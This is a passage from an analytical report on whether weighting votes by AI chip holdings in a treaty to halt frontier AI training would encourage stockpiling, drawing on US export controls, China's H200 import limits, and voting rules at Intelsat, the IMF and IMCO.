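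"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the number format, and taking the highest result across formats. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, notes that this threshold covers almost any AI data center. Negotiators who disagree about whether to compare chips at 8 or 16 bits could use this measure in a voting formula.

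Data centers that already served these companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." Qualifying shipments already in transit got a separate 30-day allowance. A Chinese company that hurried to rent capacity in early November may have gained only three months of access.

The rule quickly affected investment too. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), a secondhand account of a Bloomberg story, reported trouble with four loans worth $7.8 billion, though no lender had canceled a deal. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year, and *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) described investors and lenders there reassessing the risks. If a treaty credited chips by location, a rule like this would leave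 Malaysia with fewer future votes. China would get votes for the chips its companies rent abroad only if the treaty credited chips to the user's home country.

### What notice changes

| Rule | Earlier warning | Time between announcement and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's foreign-made chips, 2020 | Restrictions on Huawei from May 2019 | 120 days for chips in production |
| A800 and H800, 2023 | Press reports by August 2023 | 30 days planned, 6 for Nvidia |
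| High-bandwidth memory, 2024 | Press reports by August 2024 | 29 days |
| H20, 2025 | Fears of a ban in early 2025 | None |
| Remote access, 2026 | House bill in January, press reports from August | 4 days, plus 90 for existing services |

Formal notice mainly affects deliveries. Making an AI chip takes months, so with 30 days' notice a supplier can only send new customers chips that it has finished or nearly finished, or that it had meant for someone else. Nvidia therefore spent October 2023 trying to bring forward orders for 2024, and losing 25 days of notice mattered to its Chinese customers. It mattered much less to Nvidia, which told investors in a filing quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* that strong demand elsewhere would prevent any meaningful near-term effect on its results.

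Buyers order chips in response to rumors of new controls. The Financial Times reported the $5 billion of orders about ten weeks before BIS announced its 2023 rule, and buyers placed the $16 billion of H20 orders before the government had told even Nvidia about a license requirement. Buyers who waited for an official announcement would have received very few chips.

Buyers also had good reason not to rely on grace periods. Before BIS released its first major chip rule in October 2022, it sent Nvidia and other companies letters restricting some exports to China. The same thing happened a year later, according to Export Compliance Daily. The H20 requirement then came without public notice. Short notice limits last-minute deliveries, but each surprise probably makes buyers more eager to hold a reserve at all times, as ByteDance did in 2025.

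Long notice creates a different risk for buyers, that the rule may never be enforced. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for AI chips across much of the world. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Any company that had bought chips early because of the rule had not needed to. A state that bought chips to gain votes during treaty talks would face the same risk, because the talks could fail or settle on a different formula.

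### Stockpiling or ordinary demand

A surge in orders before a deadline may include extra purchases, purchases made earlier than planned, and growth that would have happened anyway. The usual test is to compare the surge with the earlier trend and then look for a dip after the deadline.

The 2023 orders look fairly ordinary beside the worldwide trend. The four Chinese companies ordered $1 billion of chips for 2023 and $4 billion for 2024, a fourfold rise. Nvidia (2023) reported that its worldwide data center revenue had also risen nearly fourfold, by 279%, in the year to October. Chinese companies had also been slow to start. Early in 2023, most of the country's internet giants had fewer than a few thousand chips suitable for training large language models, according to employees who spoke to the Financial Times.

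In hindsight, the orders look less ordinary. Nvidia's data center revenue rose to about 2.4 times the previous year's level in its next fiscal year, which roughly matches calendar 2024. At that rate, the Chinese companies' $1 billion would have become $2.4 billion, leaving $1.6 billion of the orders that fear of controls might explain. That remainder may be too high, because the $1 billion may leave out chips that arrived earlier in 2023. Nvidia offered a more routine explanation in Yicai Global's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, saying that internet and cloud companies spend billions on data center equipment every year and often order many months ahead.

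The H20 figures allow a better comparison because both orders and shipments are known. Nvidia's revenue from China had grown from $10.3 billion to $17 billion in the previous fiscal year. Growth at the same rate would have brought it to about $28 billion, or $7 billion a quarter. Customers ordered more than twice that, $16 billion, in three months, but Nvidia shipped or meant to ship $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter to April, almost exactly the amount the trend predicted. Customers expected the rest by the end of the year, so they seem to have ordered well over half a year's purchases early to secure a place in the queue. The comparison is rough because the revenue figures include products other than AI chips.

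Buyers can also place orders at little financial risk, because if a ban stops delivery, the supplier may be left with the chips, as Nvidia was in April 2025. Order totals therefore overstate what buyers would have paid to hold a stockpile. Nvidia later asked Chinese customers to pay for H200s in full upfront, apparently in response.

A drop in sales after an export ban is weak evidence of earlier stockpiling, because the ban stops sales whether or not buyers have stocked up. TSMC's revenue from China would have collapsed in late 2020 even if Huawei had bought nothing extra. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia's quarterly sales to customers billed in China had fallen to $2.8 billion, from $3.7 billion a year earlier, but the license requirement could explain the whole decline. Billing addresses are also a poor guide to where chips go. Sales billed in Singapore rose 80% to $10.1 billion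 over the same period, and Nvidia said it almost always shipped those products elsewhere.

What buyers do with the chips reveals more. Huawei's inventories grew far faster than its sales, which ordinary demand does not explain well. But stored chips or large purchases alone prove little. The H200s in Hong Kong are there because of Chinese import limits and a shortage of power. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* relayed a Financial Times report in October 2026 that Chinese technology companies had bought over a million gaming and workstation processors because they could not get enough computing power for AI. The companies appear to have wanted the processors for immediate use.

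Whether purchases are additional or just early matters less for allocating votes than for analyzing the market. If a treaty measured holdings on a single day, a state that bought next year's chips early would gain as many votes as one that bought the same number of chips it would otherwise never have wanted. The H20 orders suggest that buyers are quick to try to stockpile, and the shipments suggest that suppliers often cannot meet the demand.

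### Losing access and gaining votes

An export control threatens future access to chips, whereas a voting formula would reward holding them. Suppose a company could buy a $20,000 chip a year before it needs one. The price of a given level of performance falls by about a third each year, so buying early wastes about $6,600. If a ban would cost the company $15,000 in lost business, buying early makes sense only if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 44%. At 30%, the expected loss from a ban is $4,500, so it should wait.

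Now suppose that its government values the votes from one more chip at $3,000 and pays the company that much to buy early. The payment and the risk of a ban together make buying early worth $7,500, so the company buys. The export control episodes show that Chinese companies took the risk of a ban seriously and acted on it within weeks or months, but they are not evidence of how much governments would care about the vote, on which the $3,000 depends.

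Buyers who wanted votes would also have chosen different chips, because the H20 offers little arithmetic speed for its price. It has plenty of memory, which makes it good at running models, but only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. $16 billion would buy 1.3 million H20s at roughly $12,000 each, equal to about 200,000 H100s, or 1% of a world total of 20 million. Each H100-equivalent would cost $80,000, about three times the price of an H200. Chinese companies accepted that price because they wanted to run AI models and could not legally buy anything better.

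A vote could also draw in many more buyers than export controls did. An export control gives the companies it targets a reason to stockpile chips, but gives their foreign rivals little reason to do the same. Under compute-weighted voting, the United States might respond to Chinese purchases by buying more chips itself. None of the export control episodes included such a race, so states might spend more than the Chinese companies did.

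Export controls sometimes exempt chips that buyers already have, which gives buyers who expect an exemption a reason to acquire chips before the controls take effect. BIS guidance from May 2026, for example, did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using chips they already had. The benefit of such an exemption is continued use of the chips, and it does not increase when a rival holds fewer.

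A halt agreement could lead states to stockpile chips both to gain votes and to avoid losing access. If the agreement restricted chip sales, as the MIRI draft would, a state that expected it to pass would have reason to fear losing access, much as Huawei did, even if chips carried no votes. The export control episodes are a direct precedent for buying driven by that fear. A surge in purchases before a halt would therefore not prove that states were buying votes, and dropping compute-weighted voting from the treaty would not necessarily prevent such a surge.

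## China's limits on its own firms' chip imports

Chinese companies hurried to buy chips whenever they expected the US government to block sales. In December 2025 the US reopened sales of a far better chip than the H20, but the Chinese government limited its own companies' purchases. Its decision is the strongest recent evidence that a state doesn't always want as much compute as it can get.

### How the H200 became legal to sell

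The H200 was the most powerful AI chip on the market until Nvidia introduced its Blackwell generation in late 2024, and American rules barred its sale to China. After trade talks between the two governments, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% surcharge, though Blackwell chips remained banned. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), Trump said he had told President Xi Jinping about the decision and that Xi had responded favorably.

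By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives the limit as up to 100,000 chips per company. If the same limit applied to all ten, they could have bought a million chips, with about half as much compute as China had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. The companies would have paid for this extra compute, at no cost to the Chinese government.

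### What Beijing let in

Chinese policy shifted during 2026, but few chips arrived. In January, TRT World reported that customs authorities had told agents the H200 was not permitted, and that Beijing's hesitation had become the main barrier to shipments. About two weeks later, the government seemed to relent. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) described the first approvals, for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, as a sign of warmer relations before a planned visit by Trump. HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* put the three companies' total at 400,000 chips.

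Deliveries on that scale did not follow. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China, and MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) noted that Beijing still had not formally approved imports.

A more modest plan emerged in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) relayed a report that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. Each company had to say how many it needed and why. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, added that companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. According to Tom's Hardware, every purchase also needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning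 agency.

In August, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each. Regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest of their allowance outside the mainland, and said they could ship chips to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. AsiaOne reported that by early November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each and small quantities had come in through intermediaries, while about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong. Beijing had not yet approved large-volume imports. Even if all ten licensed companies had received 10,000 chips each, the total would be a tenth of what Washington was apparently willing to let them buy.

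These numbers come from unnamed people, and the 600,000 figure comes from only two. But Nvidia's own forecasts support the general picture. In May and August, Nvidia told investors that its outlook assumed no data center compute revenue from China. It assumed the same in November for the quarter that ends in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If Nvidia had 600,000 chips unsold or undelivered, it would presumably have preferred to forecast some revenue from China.

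### The H20 in 2025

The Chinese government had already discouraged purchases of the weaker H20. The US government halted sales of the chip in April 2025 and began licensing them in July. In August, Fortune relayed reports by Bloomberg and the Financial Times that Chinese officials were pressing companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying the H20.

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July. This is weak evidence of Beijing's influence, because the licenses had only just begun to arrive. The press reports also describe pressure on companies rather than a published ban. But the government did much the same with a different chip a few months later, which makes the reports more convincing.

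Turning away the H20 also meant giving up less computing power, because the chip is much slower than the H200. The H200s in Hong Kong count as 600,000 H100-equivalents, close to a third of all the computing power China had at the end of 2025, while the same number of H20s would count as 90,000. Beijing was therefore giving up far more in 2026, when Chinese labs were struggling to find enough computing power.

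### Why Beijing held back

The Chinese ministries involved did not answer Reuters' questions about the Hong Kong stock, and most accounts of their motives come from journalists and analysts. Reuters attributes the limits to concern about dependence on American technology. The sudden halt to H20 sales had given Chinese officials a new reason for that concern.

The Financial Times reported that China was keeping H200s off the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. The analysts in Feng's article called the July plan a "middle-ground solution" that would ease a shortage of chips for training while Chinese manufacturers developed better ones. The goal of reducing dependence on foreign chips is hard to separate from industrial policy, because a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips takes a sale away from a domestic supplier, and a strong domestic supplier is the obvious way to reduce dependence.

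Two other explanations fit the facts less well. Beijing has said that American chips could pose a cybersecurity risk, according to The Straits Times, but it was willing to let leading labs train models on them. Abdullahi's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* pointed to the American licensing terms and an unusual requirement to route the chips through the United States. Objections to these terms may have delayed the first shipments, but they do not explain well why 600,000 chips that had reached Hong Kong went no farther.

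Industrial policy also explains which purchases officials were willing to allow. They wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference (running finished models) and to buy H200s for training, where Chinese chips are further behind. Refusing all purchases would have hurt the country's best AI labs, while unrestricted imports would have taken customers from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers.

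Beijing may be accepting less compute now in order to have a supply later that no foreign government can cut off, so its import limits don't mean it is indifferent to compute. It would therefore be a mistake to predict China's chip holdings next year by assuming it will take every chip it can get, though that assumption might work rather well over ten years.

### What the companies wanted

The companies' behavior looks much more like stockpiling. In October 2026, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s. These cards are made for powerful desktop computers and are weaker than the H200, and American rules allow Nvidia to sell them to China. Orders from all Chinese customers passed 6 million, while Nvidia expected to make at most 3 million for the whole world in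 2027.

The buyers mainly want the cards for inference, according to the Korean article *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026). In 2025, Chinese companies were reluctant to buy a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it was overpriced. Nvidia has since discontinued the 6000D, and its price in China has doubled.

The orders show a severe shortage but are a poor guide to how many chips the buyers will eventually hold. Nvidia warned partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, and a later Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the share even lower. Commercial shipments will not begin until early 2027. Customers who expect rationing also have a reason to order more than they need.

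Prices are better evidence of demand. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $0.9 million) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Eight H200s cost about $216,000 at the price Nvidia reportedly charged Chinese customers. The server contains other parts, and buyers may not pay the asking price, but a gap this wide suggests that companies would quickly buy many of the chips in Hong Kong if the government let them.

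The contest model treats each state as a single buyer that weighs a chip's value against its price. In China, companies decide how many chips they want, and the planning commission decides how many of those they may import. An estimate of the country's demand for votes based on its companies' orders would therefore be far too high. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a government that cared about votes could tell companies to buy chips they had no commercial use for.

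### Whether votes would change Beijing's mind

Beijing set its import policy when having more chips did not give a country more votes. Its decisions suggest that it cared more about protecting domestic chipmakers and being independent of American suppliers than about the immediate use of 600,000 H200s. Those decisions don't show whether Beijing would choose the same way if the chips also gave it a say over when frontier training could resume.

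There is a good case that the government would let the Hong Kong chips in. They already exist, companies want them, and officials could admit them far faster than anyone could build a factory. Suppose China has 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and the formula leaves out the Hong Kong stock until it enters the mainland. Admitting all 600,000 chips would raise China's share of the votes from 10% to 12.6%. The only drawback for the government would be the harm to its chip industry, which it could limit by reserving the imports for training, as it already planned to do.

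But 12.6% is still far below the third of the votes that China would need to block a two-thirds decision on its own. A government that had turned down the chips when they brought only computing power might not accept them for an extra 2.6 percentage points of the vote, unless it had allies whose votes would bring the bloc up to a third.

The 600,000 chips' share of the votes would also shrink if the treaty kept updating its weights. The chips would carry 2.9% of all votes just after their admission. If the world's stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, they would carry 1.1% after one year and 0.4% after two. China would need new chips every year to maintain its share, and the United States could withdraw the H200 licenses at any time. The United States would have more reason to do so than it has now, because every chip it let Nvidia sell to China would dilute American votes.

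If voting weights were updated regularly over a decade, Beijing might therefore spend more on domestic production and keep its import limits, since each Chinese-made chip would bring votes as well as business for a domestic manufacturer. However, China could not expand production quickly, because American-led controls restrict its access to advanced chipmaking equipment. If the reference date were only a year away, imports would be almost the only way to gain many votes in time.

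A voting formula based on the number of chips would make it easier for Beijing to gain votes from weaker domestic processors, while one based on H100-equivalents would make the H200s in Hong Kong more tempting.

Either response would defeat part of the purpose of a halt. Imports would immediately give Chinese labs access to more compute. Domestic factories would take longer to add compute, but they would keep producing chips after the vote, outside the reach of American export controls.

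### Whose votes the Hong Kong chips would be

The 600,000 chips are 3% of a world total of 20 million, and a voting formula could credit them to China, to the United States or to nobody.

If the formula counted chips by location, China would probably get the votes for chips in Hong Kong, because Hong Kong is part of China. Beijing could then keep its import limits without losing votes. Chips kept in a Hong Kong warehouse would count toward its share but wouldn't compete with Huawei's products in the mainland. If the treaty followed customs borders instead, the same chips would add no votes for the mainland, and the drafters would have to decide whether to count Hong Kong's holdings as China's.

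It is less clear who owns the chips. In August Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Many of these may be the same chips that Reuters' sources described in November. An ownership formula would credit them to the United States if Nvidia still owned them, but probably to China if Chinese companies had paid for them in full, as Nvidia had asked customers to do. Nvidia and its customers could also shift those votes from one country to the other by signing a contract the day before the reference date, without moving any chips.

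If only installed chips counted, the Hong Kong stock would bring no votes until someone put the chips into a data center with enough electricity, which Hong Kong lacks. A formula based on use would also give no votes for chips in storage, and once the chips were running, it would credit the user's country.

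## Votes tied to measured quantities at Intelsat, the IMF and the UN shipping agency

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong brought nobody any votes, so three older organizations offer better evidence on how members behave when a measured quantity brings influence. At Intelsat, votes depended on satellite traffic. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, they depend partly on economic statistics. At the United Nations' shipping agency, the countries with the largest fleets had a right to most of the seats on a committee. Members of all three argued hard over what to measure. The treaties, official papers and histories contain no clear example of a member changing the quantity itself to gain influence, but most were not written to look for one.

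### Satellite traffic at Intelsat

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's joint AGI project, began in 1964 as an international organization that owned communications satellites and charged for their use. It had no satellite in orbit until 1965, so its founders had no satellite traffic to count. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that they estimated use from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. The decision to include domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometers raised the American share of the votes because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

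The founders also agreed that later members could together hold no more than 17% of the votes, which kept the American share from falling below 50.5%. Under these interim rules, no other country could have taken control by using satellites more. The allies had influence because important decisions required another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American ones.

Intelsat's permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), took effect in 1973. Under the treaty and its companion operating agreement, each member's investment share equaled its percentage of all use of Intelsat's satellites, with a minimum of 0.05%. The share determined how much capital the member had to put in and how much money it got back. Intelsat reset the shares every March 1 and adjusted them whenever a member joined or left.

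Intelsat measured a member's use by dividing the charges the member owed for the six months before the reset by the number of days on which it owed any. Use on fewer than 90 days did not count. Because of this averaging, an established user gained fairly little from a last-minute surge. If it doubled its traffic for the final 90 days, its average would have risen by only about 50%. But a newcomer that started 90 days before the reset got credit for its full daily rate, as if it had used satellites at that rate for all six months.

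Intelsat had two assemblies in which each member had one vote, so traffic brought votes only on the Board of Governors, which ran the satellite system. A governor's votes came from the part of the member's investment share that reflected international public services, such as telephone calls between countries, and a few kinds of domestic service, such as calls across the high seas. Other domestic traffic, such as television programs sent within a large country, raised the capital a member owed but earned it no votes.

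Traffic also affected who sat on the board. Each year the members set a minimum investment share for a seat, aiming for about twenty governors. Smaller users could combine their shares to reach the minimum, and a few regional groups could have a governor however little they used the system. A member just below the minimum therefore had a stronger reason to increase its traffic than one well above it. Similarly, a state would place a high value on the last few chips it needed for a large enough share of the vote to block decisions.

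Members could also gain votes more directly. A member whose share was about to rise could ask to keep its old one, and other members could volunteer to take the difference, along with its votes and capital payments. The drafters evidently expected some members to see a larger share as a burden. Members could gain votes this way only when others declined them, so the arrangement did not encourage anyone to use more satellite capacity.

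### The 40% limit on one governor's votes

The permanent treaty also barred any governor from casting more than 40% of the board's votes, no matter how much traffic the governor represented. The excess went to the other governors in equal shares.

Suppose the board had 21 governors and American traffic was worth 50% of the votes. The American governor would cast 40%, the limit, and each of the other twenty would receive an extra half a percentage point. A governor with 10% would rise to 10.5%, while one with 1% would rise to 1.5%, a 50% increase. If American traffic then grew until it was worth 60% of the votes, the American governor would still cast 40%, and the other two would have 9% and 1.8%. Above the limit, extra American traffic would have moved votes from the larger foreign users to the smaller ones without giving the United States any more.

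The limit alone did not remove the American veto. If the board could not reach unanimity, a substantive decision needed at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, and a governor with 40% could prevent that alone. But the treaty also let all but three of the governors pass a decision, however many votes they held. On a board of 21, any 18 governors could therefore overrule the United States, which needed three allies to stop them regardless of how much traffic it had.

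Forethought's history mentions no member that used satellites more in order to gain votes. But it mainly covers how Intelsat began, so the omission is only weak evidence that no member did. Traffic records could provide a better test, because the six months of use that counted toward votes ran from September to February. If members inflated their use to gain votes, traffic should have risen in those months and fallen back after March 1 by more than seasonal changes in telephone calls would explain.

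### The IMF's quota formula

Each IMF member has a quota. According to the fund's Diriyah Guiding Principles (IMF, 2026), quotas determine members' required contributions and guide how much they can borrow. They also determine voting power, together with basic votes, which are the same for every member.

The IMF's current quota formula, which dates from 2008, uses four variables, each expressed as a share of the world total. *Quota Formula Review* (2012), an IMF staff paper, gives their weights and measurement periods.

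| Variable | Weight | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Y: GDP, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% adjusted for local prices | 50% | Three-year average |
| O: openness, the sum of current payments to and receipts from abroad | 30% | Five-year average |
| V: variability of current receipts and net capital flows | 15% | Thirteen years |
| R: official reserves, such as foreign currency and gold | 5% | Twelve-month average |

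The calculated quota share is

(0.5Y + 0.3O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^0.95,

which staff then rescale so that all the shares add up to 100%. The exponent, called the compression factor, slightly narrows the gap between large and small economies. If one country's weighted average is 20 times another's, its calculated share is only about 17 times as large.

Reserves are the variable most like chips, because a government can buy more of them. But they have a weight of only 5%, so a government that raised its share of the world's reserves by one percentage point would gain just 0.05 points of calculated quota before compression. In the figures that the IMF used in 2012, China held 29% of the world's reserves, which added only about 1.5 points to its weighted average. Under compute-weighted voting, a country with 29% of the world's chips would get 29% of the votes. Reserves are also averaged over twelve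 months, so those bought a month before the end of the period count for only a twelfth of their value.

Even so, some members of the IMF's executive board worried that the quota formula would reward countries for accumulating too many reserves, and asked for a cap on how much counted. In *A New Quota Formula* (2007), IMF staff tested caps based on the ratio of reserves to a country's foreign payments, money supply or GDP. These generally had little effect on calculated shares, so staff concluded that excess reserves could not distort the formula much even without a cap. They also pointed out that a cap could create new incentives. One that rose with a country's money supply, for example, might seem to reward loose monetary policy.

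The members kept reserves in the formula with a small weight and no cap. Neither staff paper names a country that built up reserves to gain votes. Such a country would be hard to identify because governments have stronger reasons to hold reserves, including protecting against financial crises and managing their exchange rates. The papers show that members saw the incentive and that staff thought it too small to matter much.

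### Why IMF quotas change slowly

Members negotiate their quotas, using the formula only as a guide. The IMF (2007) explained that its founding treaty did not say how to determine quotas and that its board had never formally adopted a method. In the fourteenth general review, part of a 2010 reform package, members used the formula to distribute 60% of the total increase in quotas and gave it only a supplementary role in distributing the rest.

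The IMF reviews quotas at least every five years, but a review does not have to change members' shares. Negotiations are slow because a member whose economy has grown can gain a larger share only if others accept smaller ones. For the fifteenth review, IMF staff expected that members would have to settle the main issues as a package, and discussed limits on how far any member's share could fall.

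Even after IMF members agree on a quota increase, each has to consent to its own. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025) noted that two members had still not consented to their increases from the fourteenth review, about fifteen years after the package that contained that review. In December 2023 the fund's governors approved the next increase, which would raise total quotas by 50%. Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026) reported in April that the United States Congress had not yet approved it. In August the board extended the deadline for consent to November 15, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026).

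Delays in changing IMF quotas greatly weaken any incentive to accumulate reserves for votes. A government that bought reserves this year might wait a decade for a larger quota, and might never get one. The same delays would cause more trouble in a body that weighted votes by chips. At recent growth rates, the chips in existence at the start of a five-year interval would make up less than 1% of the world's stock at the end, so votes based on them would be almost no guide to who held computing power by then.

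### Arguments over the formula

IMF members could gain much more by changing the formula than by changing their reserves. The clearest example is the treatment of GDP. Developing economies look smaller at market exchange rates than at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower local prices. In simulations the IMF published in 2007, switching the GDP variable entirely from market rates to purchasing power parity cut the advanced economies' combined share from 70.8% to 58.1%, and the American share from 23.1% to 18.3%. The secretariat of the G24, a group of developing countries, was among those that had argued for purchasing power parity. The formula's 60–40 blend of the two measures was a compromise.

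Trade within the euro area caused a similar dispute. The same paper found that leaving out merchandise trade inside currency unions would cut the euro countries' combined share by 2.8 percentage points. To gain 2.8 points through reserves, before compression, a country would have to add 56% of the world's reserves to its own, which would take far more resources than arguing about definitions.

Members also keep variables that work badly. Variability is supposed to indicate which countries may need to borrow, but IMF staff found almost no relationship between the two and suggested in 2012 that members could drop it. J. J. Polak, then a member of the executive board, had suggested the same in 1981. The 2008 formula, which includes variability, was still in use in April 2026, although members had agreed to work on a new one, according to the IMF (2026). Any change to a formula hurts some members,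 who can object, so negotiators who accepted a poor measure of compute might be stuck with it too.

IMF staff used to selectively adjust figures in the quota database but stopped after the 2008 reform. The 2012 paper does not say whether members had lobbied for particular adjustments. It gives no example of a government falsifying its statistics to gain quota, but that does not rule out that some did.

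There is better evidence that members could gain influence by lending or giving money. IMF staff list several countries whose past or expected financial contributions helped them obtain larger quotas, including Italy in 1964, Saudi Arabia in 1981 and later Japan. The World Bank went further in 2010 by basing 20% of a realignment of its members' shareholdings on contributions to its fund for the poorest countries. It also gave some protection to countries that had substantially increased their pledges for the next round.

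None of this proves that governments paid to gain votes, but it is the closest either institution came to selling influence. The money went into a common fund that could help other members, whereas a state that bought chips to gain votes would keep the chips.

### Liberia, Panama and the largest fleets

The shipping dispute was about whose ships counted in allocating seats on a committee. In 1948, governments agreed to create the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization. Its Maritime Safety Committee would have fourteen members, and at least eight had to be "the largest ship-owning nations." The remaining seats would go to other countries with an important interest in maritime safety, such as those that supplied many sailors.

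When IMCO's assembly first met, in January 1959, it had a list ranking members' fleets by registered tonnage, which counts every ship under a country's flag. Liberia came third and Panama eighth, but foreigners owned many of their ships. De Bandt (1961) pointed out in *L'aspect juridique des "Pavillons de complaisance"* that both countries allowed ships with entirely foreign owners to register.

The assembly voted on the countries one at a time, in the order of the list. It rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and gave their places to the countries ranked ninth and tenth. The British delegate argued that ships had "really to belong" to a country for it to count as ship-owning, and that Liberia and Panama could contribute little to maritime safety. The United States replied that the two countries together had 15% of the world's active fleet and that the eight largest fleets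 should qualify automatically. The assembly then asked the International Court of Justice whether it had formed the committee lawfully.

In its 1960 advisory opinion *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization*, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to five that the organization had not properly constituted the committee. The majority held that eight of the committee's places had to go to the countries with the most registered tonnage. Norway had suggested adjusting each country's registered tonnage by subtracting ships that foreigners owned and adding those that its own citizens had registered elsewhere. The judges thought it too difficult to establish who ultimately owned each ship, and preferred registered tonnage because it was "practical, certain and capable of easy application."

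They also noted that IMCO used registered tonnage for other purposes. Four days after it rejected Liberia, the assembly set membership fees based mainly on each country's registered tonnage. Liberia would have paid as the owner of the third-largest fleet, even though its opponents denied that the fleet was really Liberian.

A treaty that weighted votes by chips would face a similar choice between crediting chips to the country where they are located and crediting them to the country of their owners. The court's practical objection to tracing owners is weaker for chips, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Shipping companies were far more numerous, and their shareholders could live anywhere.

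The court also argued that because the committee could only recommend safety rules, its work depended on governments with authority over a large part of the world's ships, whoever owned them. This supports counting chips by location, since a halt to AI training would likewise depend on the governments that could inspect data centers and shut them down.

The opinion contains no evidence that Liberia or Panama had attracted ships in order to win a seat. In the debate that the court summarized, their opponents did not accuse them of it. The accusation would have helped the opponents' case, so its absence is some evidence against that motive, though they were arguing about what the treaty meant and did not need to prove a motive. Both countries also had a commercial reason to welcome foreign ships, because registries charge fees.

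The seats gave countries little reason to build up tonnage unless they ranked close to eighth place. Liberia's registered tonnage put it safely in the top eight, and more ships would not have earned it another seat. The ninth-ranked country had the most to gain from adding a few ships or persuading the assembly not to count another country's. In 1959 the countries ranked ninth and tenth both gained seats because the assembly refused to count other countries' ships.

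### What extra influence cost

Like chips, the quantities measured at these organizations could earn money while bringing influence. Telephone companies charged customers for the calls they sent through Intelsat, registries collected fees from shipowners, and governments can earn interest on their reserves. In the contest model, such income encourages spending on influence, so a high price does not obviously explain the lack of recorded cases.

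Votes at Intelsat cost far less than votes tied to chips would, even allowing for half a century of inflation. Intelsat's treaty initially limited members' net capital plus outstanding contracts to $500 million, so a share of one percentage point would have required at most about $5 million in capital. Intelsat also aimed to pay members a return on that capital close to market interest rates, with an allowance for risk. In the example with 20 million chips, state B would have to spend roughly $2.6 billion to $6.4 billion to raise its share from 15% to 16%.

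The more serious cost at Intelsat was paying for traffic. A member without enough customers could in principle have leased circuits and left them idle, and the charges would have counted as use. Intelsat paid out its surplus in proportion to investment shares, so a member with a 10% share could expect to get back only about ten cents of each extra dollar, with the rest going to other members. It would also have had to pay again before the next reset, whereas a government could count the same chip at several resets.

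Liberia and Panama could attract ships with low fees and favorable laws instead of buying them, an approach closer to subsidizing a data center than to buying chips. But a larger fleet meant a larger bill from IMCO, just as a larger share meant more capital at Intelsat and a larger quota means a larger contribution at the IMF. Compute-weighted voting does not by itself require members with more votes to contribute more. A treaty could add that requirement by charging members a fee for each countable chip, but the fee would also give them a reason to hide chips, which would weaken one of the few advantages of weighting votes this way.

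Influence in these organizations was probably also worth less than a vote on frontier AI training would be. Intelsat's governors decided on matters such as satellite contracts and charges, and IMCO's committee made recommendations about safety at sea. IMF votes can matter a great deal to a country in financial trouble, but extra reserves bring very few votes. A government that expected a vote on frontier training to affect its security might respond to an incentive that Intelsat's members ignored.

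Some members may have added telephone traffic, foreign ships or currency reserves partly to gain votes, without anyone noticing. All three look like ordinary business, and the members had no reason to announce that they also wanted votes.

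## Oil reserves and capacity as the basis for OPEC quotas

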